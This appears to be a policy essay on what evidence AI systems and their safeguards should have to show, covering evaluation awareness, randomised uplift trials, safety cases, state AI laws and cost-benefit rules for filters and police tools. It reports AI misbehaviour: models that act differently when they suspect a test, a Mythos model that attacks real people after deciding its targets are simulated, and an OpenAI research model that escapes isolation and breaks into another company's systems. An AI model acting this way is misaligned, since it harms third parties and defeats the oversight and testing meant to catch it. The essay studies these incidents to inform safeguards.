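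Testing is even harder when the AI model may behave differently under test. Developers often use one model to monitor another by reading the other's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release.

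One sign is how often models mention that they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one set of alignment tests.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 such tests and sees no bad behaviour. The 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and behaves better when it does, only the other 40 are evidence about ordinary use. Forty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. This is a pessimistic reading, because a model can raise the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. The developer can't tell from the clean record alone whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

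A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, the earlier model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

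A developer shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real. The model could make the same mistake at work, with access to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real work, as OpenAI does with its staff's coding sessions. They can also vary how artificial a test looks and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model misbehaves in 2% of the realistic versions and in none of the obviously artificial ones, the artificial ones are poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Neither method helps much if the model can recognise even the realistic versions as tests.

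### What a randomised trial can add

Randomised trials avoid part of this problem by measuring what people achieve with a model. The largest such study of laboratory work so far, Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. A core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it.

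This bears directly on filters, because blocking novices' questions has little effect if they do no better with AI than with a search engine.

But the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it succeeded, so the data are compatible with anything from an 80% fall in the completion rate to almost a tripling. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

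Results on the individual tasks, which more people completed, were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. The trial also took place in summer 2025, with models that are now out of date, so its results are a poor reason to drop a safeguard in late 2026.

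Until recently, researchers had no common standards for this kind of trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines based on five principles:

- The outcome should capture the ability of interest. A longer or more fluent answer might score well without showing any more skill.
- The difference between the groups should come from the AI. Researchers should keep the model version fixed and check whether people in the control group are secretly using AI.
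- Researchers should state which people, tasks and models the result applies to.
- The statistics should support the conclusion, with enough participants and an interval around each estimate.
- Others should be able to see what the researchers did and repeat the analysis.

The guidelines also set a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of 5%. This reduces false positives, which makes sense when a company claims its tool helps people. It is riskier when testing whether a model helps people do harm, because a trial of a given size is more likely to miss a real danger. The number of events needed to detect a halving rises from 47 to about 80. For safety questions, the upper end of the confidence interval is usually more informative than whether the result is significant.

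A trial could also test a safeguard directly, using harmless tasks that need similar skills to dangerous ones. Researchers would adapt the filter to treat the harmless subject as forbidden, then randomly assign people to use the internet alone, an unfiltered model or a filtered model. If 20% succeeded with the internet, 30% with the unfiltered model and 22% with the filtered one, the filter would have removed eight of the ten percentage points that the model added to the success rate. Detecting the difference between 30% and 22% would take about 470 people in each group, so this one comparison would need around six times as many people as the novice trial.

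False refusals take much less work to study because they are more common and the people affected are easy to find. A company could randomly assign ordinary users to one of two versions of a filter and count how many abandon legitimate work. To avoid letting dangerous answers through, it could first run the new version alongside the old one, without affecting what users see, and have staff review the cases where the two versions' decisions differ. Staff would also need to check a sample of conversations that both versions allowed to find out what both missed. The GPT-4o rollback showed that user ratings alone would be a poor measure for such a test.

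### Safety cases and staged reviews

No single test is enough, so some developers are trying to combine their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

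OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
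| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

The order is sensible because each stage produces evidence about real use before more people depend on the model. But internal deployment is a large step. It gives the model access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code, so the model could do serious damage before the public uses it.

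OpenAI's reviews are also mostly internal. Under its Preparedness Framework, which sets safety requirements for its most capable models, a group of its safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release. OpenAI has also committed to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges, but this helps only if someone looks for that evidence.

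A safety case argues that a system's remaining risk is acceptable, while an impact evaluation measures how much a safeguard reduces harm. There may be an excellent case for releasing a model that is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, even if its filter does nothing. With a very dangerous model, a filter might halve the harm and still leave far too much. Companies therefore need evidence on both the remaining risk and each safeguard's contribution, particularly when deciding which safeguards to keep.

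Most safety cases for AI will rely on several layers of protection, and a reader should check whether the layers can fail together. Suppose there are four layers, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all four miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. But if 1% of dangerous actions share a feature that defeats every layer, the combined miss rate is about 1 in 100, or 100 times higher. Shared weaknesses are plausible. For instance, alignment tests and monitors may both rely on a model's written reasoning, and both would work less well if that reasoning became less informative.

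In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of its isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, which showed OpenAI that one layer of protection was not enough. OpenAI then tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. Despite the new precautions, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. According to company timings reported by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work for two and a half hours.

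OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This helps, but in September it took far longer than that for somebody to stop the work. The more relevant change may be that work now stops automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

One detected incident can't show how many others the monitor missed. France's video surveillance trial left the same gap because hardly anyone staged incidents to see whether the software would catch them. OpenAI does stage them, by having its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolation. If it published how many of those attempts succeeded and how many of the successful ones the monitor caught, outsiders could begin to estimate what share of incidents the monitor catches.

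## What should a system or safety measure have to prove, and by when?

A trial can measure what an AI system does, but officials still have to decide how large an effect is enough and what happens if the result is unclear. Recent proposals differ on whether evidence has to come before anyone uses a system, and on whether a rule meant to prevent harm should need as much evidence as the technology it restricts.

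### Pausing until the evidence exists

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI (tools built on large language models) until researchers have methods and findings specific to policing. To build an older kind of system, such as a model that predicts reoffending, developers had to define a correct answer and collect labelled cases, which also let them measure the system's errors. But a police force can give a language model a new task by writing a prompt, without deciding what a good answer would look like.

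Relins and Birks also doubt that human review can fill the gap. An officer can find what an AI summary of a long case file left out only by reading the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Such tools are also hard to confine to minor tasks, because a routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is at risk.

Relins and Birks argue that the evidence has to come first because police will find it hard to give up a tool once they have spent money on it and staff depend on it. The withdrawals in section 7 support this. But their claim that no adequate evaluation methods exist is too strong for some tasks. The Manchester trial tested a language-model tool by measuring both writing time and supervisors' ratings of the reports. Relins and Birks prefer narrow, purpose-built tools where these would do the job. A narrow task makes accuracy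 easier to measure, but a tool's impact can still go unmeasured. Police used narrow crime forecasting tools for years without knowing whether they reduced crime.

A pause also needs a way to end. Relins and Birks would let an independent body decide when the evidence is sufficient, suspend tools already in use, and require a new evaluation when a model changes. They don't say how much evidence would be enough. They also argue that findings transfer poorly between settings, so each deployment has to generate its own evidence. A pause that also stopped trials could prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to end it. A better version would ban routine use but allow silent trials and randomised pilots. It would also need a quick check for updates, because if each evaluation took a year, the body would be approving models that suppliers had already replaced.

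### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each important claim they base on an AI system's output. It would state what the output means, the evidence for that meaning, the people and setting it applies to, and who can suspend its use.

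In their main example, an employer has a model that predicts whether an applicant would stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. This plan relies on three claims: that the model predicts who will stay, that the score measures diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The employer has evidence only for the first, and only among people it hired in the past. People leave jobs because of bad managers or better offers too, so even a perfect forecast would not measure diligence.

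An assessor would then reach one of four findings:

| What the assessor finds | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | The institution rewrites or withdraws it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | The institution gathers more, narrows the use or does not rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | The institution may use the system only in that way, and must monitor it |
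| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | The institution suspends the use and reconsiders past decisions |

This is more flexible than a pause, and it covers the redress that organisations usually neglect when they withdraw a system. It also guards against concluding too much from a good trial, which may show that AI summaries save doctors time without showing that they are safe. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency department visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained made-up information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a trial that measured only time would miss the same problems in a newer one.

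The main weakness of Validity Cases is their heavy dependence on the assessor. Mukundan and colleagues reasonably reject a universal accuracy threshold, but two assessors could reach different findings from the same evidence. They acknowledge that a completed template proves nothing by itself, and that nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases lead to better decisions.

### Uses that no trial can justify

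Mukundan and colleagues say that even strong evidence that a system works does not exempt it from independent legal limits. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's preamble bases its concern partly on scientific problems with inferring emotions, which raises the question of whether a much better system should be allowed. Suppose a camera could tell with 95% accuracy when a worker was bored, and a trial showed that using it raised output by 3%. Someone who objected only to the bad science would have to reconsider, but someone who thinks employers shouldn't monitor their staff's feelings would object even more, because the system would reveal those feelings reliably.

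Evidence is still relevant to many rights arguments. Courts often ask whether an intrusion is proportionate to its benefits. Mukundan and colleagues argue that when a benefit depends on an inference about someone, it should count only as far as the evidence supports that inference. For example, a search tool that finds nobody is hard to justify even if the intrusion is mild.

If an objection to a use doesn't depend on how a trial turns out, officials should decide whether to bar the use before they commission one. A trial of emotion monitoring would subject real workers to it, and a good result would create pressure to continue. A ban may also block some beneficial uses, so lawmakers should state their reasons for it and be willing to revisit any that depend on facts.

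### Rules that produce evidence

A more permissive approach allows a system to be used but requires its developer to gather evidence about its safety. Developers would test models before release, publish the results, report harms, and let outside researchers test their products without being banned or sued. Governments could also agree in advance which findings would trigger which restrictions, so people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if signs of it appeared. This approach produces data from real use, which a pause can't, but it exposes people to the system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

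*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is about the proof that governments demand before they regulate, rather than before someone deploys a system. It warns that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on unprecedented harms until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke up on its tenth, in 1986. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

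The tobacco industry used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues fear that AI companies could do the same. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. Uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they can produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, monitoring reports and whistleblower protection.

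They criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which said that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. That article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, so the two sides disagree mainly over how firmly governments should require them.

Casper and colleagues are right that a registration rule needs much less evidence than a ban. But they are too confident that process rules have almost no downside. Such rules add paperwork, and they can make it look as if somebody has checked a system when nobody has.

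### When procedure replaces evidence

This has already happened with legal AI, according to Williams (2026) in *From Process to Evidence*. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy with an optional rule for judges. If a judge adopts it, anyone who uses AI in a court filing must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and "carefully review" the result. Williams, who works for the state's courts, examined their rules and bar associations' guidance. These documents repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that don't exist, and rely instead on training, checklists and human review.

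The state bar association acknowledged that independent benchmarks were not available, but told lawyers to vet tools for reliability anyway. Its guidance also tells legal aid organisations, which have little money, to establish their own error rates. The courts' technology division approves tools as technologically safe, but this doesn't mean they are suitable for any particular legal task.

Review catches some errors. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but finding a precedent that the tool missed means repeating the research, just as with the police summaries. Even simple checks can fail. One law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to independently verify AI output, and one of its lawyers still filed documents containing fabricated material. The court ordered that lawyer to take training courses.

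Williams identifies one exception, which is software that searches large collections of documents for those relevant to a case. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade. Experts can label a sample of the documents and calculate the share of relevant ones that the software found. This works because the collection is fixed, labelling a sample is affordable, and the legal standard is itself a rate, none of which is true for a legal argument written by a language model.

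The study covers only one state, and courts elsewhere may have done better. Still, it shows that the process rules favoured by Casper and colleagues need to require more than lawyers' signatures certifying their review. They should also require suppliers to publish their tools' error rates on a shared set of legal tasks, which would give every lawyer evidence they could use.

### What US state laws ask of developers

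In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He signed another, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The legislature's stated aim for SB 53 was "to create more transparency", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation.

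New York's RAISE Act is similar in many ways and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Many of the duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required, with a yearly review | Required, with a yearly review |
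| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| Minimum effect for a safeguard | None | None |

California's law comes closest to requiring proof in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), under which developers must describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" and use third parties to assess whether those mitigations work. But the law doesn't define "adequacy" or set a minimum amount of outside testing. A company could publish a framework, follow it exactly and still release a model whose filter prevents no harm.

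An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's final RAISE Act also omits third-party audits that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits can reveal whether a company keeps its promises, but they would show that a filter reduces harm only if someone measured its effect.

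New York has one rule that resembles a sunset clause. Under the Assembly's text of the final amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Requiring evidence about the company's safeguards as well would make each renewal a test of whether they work.

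The same text includes a partial counterfactual test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in a similar form from a source other than the kind of AI model the law covers. So a developer isn't responsible for repeating what is in a library book, but it can't excuse itself by saying a rival's model would have given the same answer.

### A rule for a police report-writing tool

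A complete rule has to state more than any of these laws do. Here is one for software that drafts police reports, with illustrative figures:

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Claim | Officers finish reports faster with the tool, and the reports are no less accurate |
| Comparator | Reports by the same officers on shifts when chance assigns them their usual templates |
| Smallest worthwhile effect | Three minutes of working time saved per report |
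| Harm limit | At most three extra reports per 100 with a serious error or omission |
| Deadline | 12 months after officers start using the tool |
| Decision-maker | The civilian body that oversees the police, after an independent evaluator publishes the results |
| Default | Permission ends, and officers go back to their templates |

The three minutes come from the price. Suppose the software costs $60 per officer per month, each officer writes 20 reports a month, and an officer's time costs $1 a minute:

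break-even saving = 60 ÷ (20 × 1) = 3 minutes per report

The tool passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the time saved is above three minutes. Switching each officer between the tool and the templates keeps most of the difference between fast and slow writers from affecting the comparison. With 100 officers, a six-month trial would cover 12,000 reports. If report times vary as much as Manchester's researchers had planned for, a tool that really saved a little over five minutes would have about an 80% chance of passing. This assumes that the tool helps all officers about equally and that the force records only active working time. Whether an officer uses the tool for a report should depend on the shift when the incident happened, so that officers can't save their hardest reports for days when they have the tool.

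Accuracy takes more work to check. Reviewers who don't know which reports used AI would compare a random sample with the camera footage. Suppose 10% of ordinary reports contain a serious error or omission. If the tool makes no difference, the number of reports needed in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of three percentage points is:

n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 1,570

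Checking both groups at half an hour per report would take about 1,570 hours, roughly one person's working year. Several police forces could share the cost. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the original drafts.

If the tool passes, permission could last two years, with a smaller trial after any major model update. If the result is unclear, the oversight body could allow one extension, but only to fix a named fault in the trial. That limit is needed because governments can otherwise keep renewing an experiment, as France has done with video surveillance.

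This rule will sometimes end a useful tool. A tool that really saved four minutes per report would pass only about a quarter of the time. If it failed, the force would lose the equivalent of one minute per report after subtracting the software's cost, or about 33 hours a month across 100 officers. That loss is small enough to accept in order to avoid keeping tools that waste money or put errors into criminal cases.

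### A rule for a misuse filter

A filter that stops an AI model from helping people build biological weapons needs a different rule:

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter makes it less likely that someone uses the model to kill many people |
| Comparator | The same model without the filter, for people who also have search engines and other models |
| Smallest worthwhile effect | 20% of the expected harm prevented |
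| Harm limit | Wrong refusals in at most 1 in 1,000 of all conversations, and 1 in 100 of those with biology researchers |
| Deadline | A review every six months, and within 30 days of anyone publishing a way around the filter |
| Decision-maker | A public body that can see the confidential evidence |
| Default | The filter stays on, but the company can't count on it when judging whether the model is safe to release |

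The filter is worth keeping if:

p × H × s > C

where p is the yearly probability of a harmful attack without the filter, H is the size of the harm, s is the share of the expected harm that the filter prevents, and C is its yearly cost. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and we value each life at $10 million, so H is $10 billion. The filter costs $1 million a year to run and wrongly refuses 100,000 requests, at an average cost to users of $10 each, so C is $2 million. The share it has to prevent is C ÷ (p × H):

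| Yearly chance of an attack without the filter | Expected harm per year | Share the filter must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | Not worth keeping even if it prevents everything |

The 20% in the rule is based on a chance of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a study leaves open whether the filter prevents 60% of the harm or none of it, and reviewers think the two are equally likely. A test of statistical significance would find no effect. But on average the filter prevents 30% of the expected harm, or $3 million a year, which is more than its $2 million cost, so an inconclusive study is not enough reason to remove it.

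Good evidence that the filter prevents less than 20% would be enough. If the filter breaches the harm limit, the company should first try to narrow it or let verified researchers bypass it.

The table also shows how much depends on p, which nobody can measure well. The decision-maker should publish the range of p it used and explain how its decision would change within that range. The company shouldn't choose p alone, because it pays for the filter and loses the refused customers, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

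### Why the defaults differ

The two rules have opposite defaults mainly because one mistake can do far more harm than the other. If a police force loses a good report-writing tool, officers spend a few more minutes on each report, and the force can buy the tool again after a better trial. Removing a working filter could lead to a deadly attack, which nobody can undo. A good trial can also show within a year whether the report-writing tool works. Attacks are so rare that a filter's effect on them may never become clear, so a rule that removed every unproven filter would remove nearly all of them.

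The defaults also make it harder to benefit from withholding evidence. For example, a supplier that wants to keep selling report-writing software has to help the police test it, and an AI company that wants to rely on its filter has to show that the filter works.

This reasoning could justify too much. If H is large enough, almost any measure seems worth keeping, however little it prevents. Someone could use the same formula to defend AI video surveillance, because terrorist attacks are also rare and terrible.

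C has to include harms that never appear in a budget. Surveillance affects everyone who walks past the cameras, and they can't easily opt out, whereas a user wrongly refused by a filter can appeal or look elsewhere. Decision-makers also shouldn't assume that s is above zero. A filter should have to make a measurable difference in tests with harmless stand-in tasks, just as surveillance software should have to find staged bags. A measure that fails such a test should lose the benefit of the doubt, even if it is meant to prevent a disaster.

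The formula also helps settle part of the dispute over evidence-based policy. A rule that requires companies to report incidents has a small C, so governments can adopt it on modest evidence. A long pause in AI development would have a far larger C, so justifying it would require a higher probability of harm, a larger potential harm or better evidence that the pause would work.

### The danger of false assurance

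The best argument against keeping unproven safety measures is that people who trust them may take more risks. Relins and Birks warn that weak oversight of police AI could become "a performative regime that 'safety-washes' decisions taken on other grounds." A company might likewise release a dangerous model to the public because the model has a filter, when it would otherwise have given access only to people it had vetted.

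This can reverse the result of the calculation. In the example, the expected harm is $10 million a year without the filter. A filter that prevents 30% reduces it to $7 million, a benefit of $3 million for a cost of $2 million. Now suppose that the company trusts the filter and offers the model to more people, which raises the yearly chance of an attack by 20% before the filter has any effect. The expected harm with the filter becomes:

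0.0012 × $10 billion × 0.7 = $8.4 million

The benefit falls to $1.6 million, less than the filter costs, unless the extra users gain enough from the model to make up the difference.

Removing the filter would avoid false assurance, but it would also give up whatever protection the filter provides. Under the rule's default, the company keeps the filter but treats the expected harm as $10 million when it decides whether to release the model, until there is good evidence that the filter works. The true figure may be lower. If $10 million is too high, the company needs other safeguards, such as limiting who can use the model. Once a study shows that the filter prevents at least 25% of the harm, the company can count on that 25% until the next review.

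The laws in California and New York forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A regulator could make that exemption harder to use by requiring companies that advertise a safeguard to publish the best estimate of its effect, the uncertainty in that estimate and the date of the last test.
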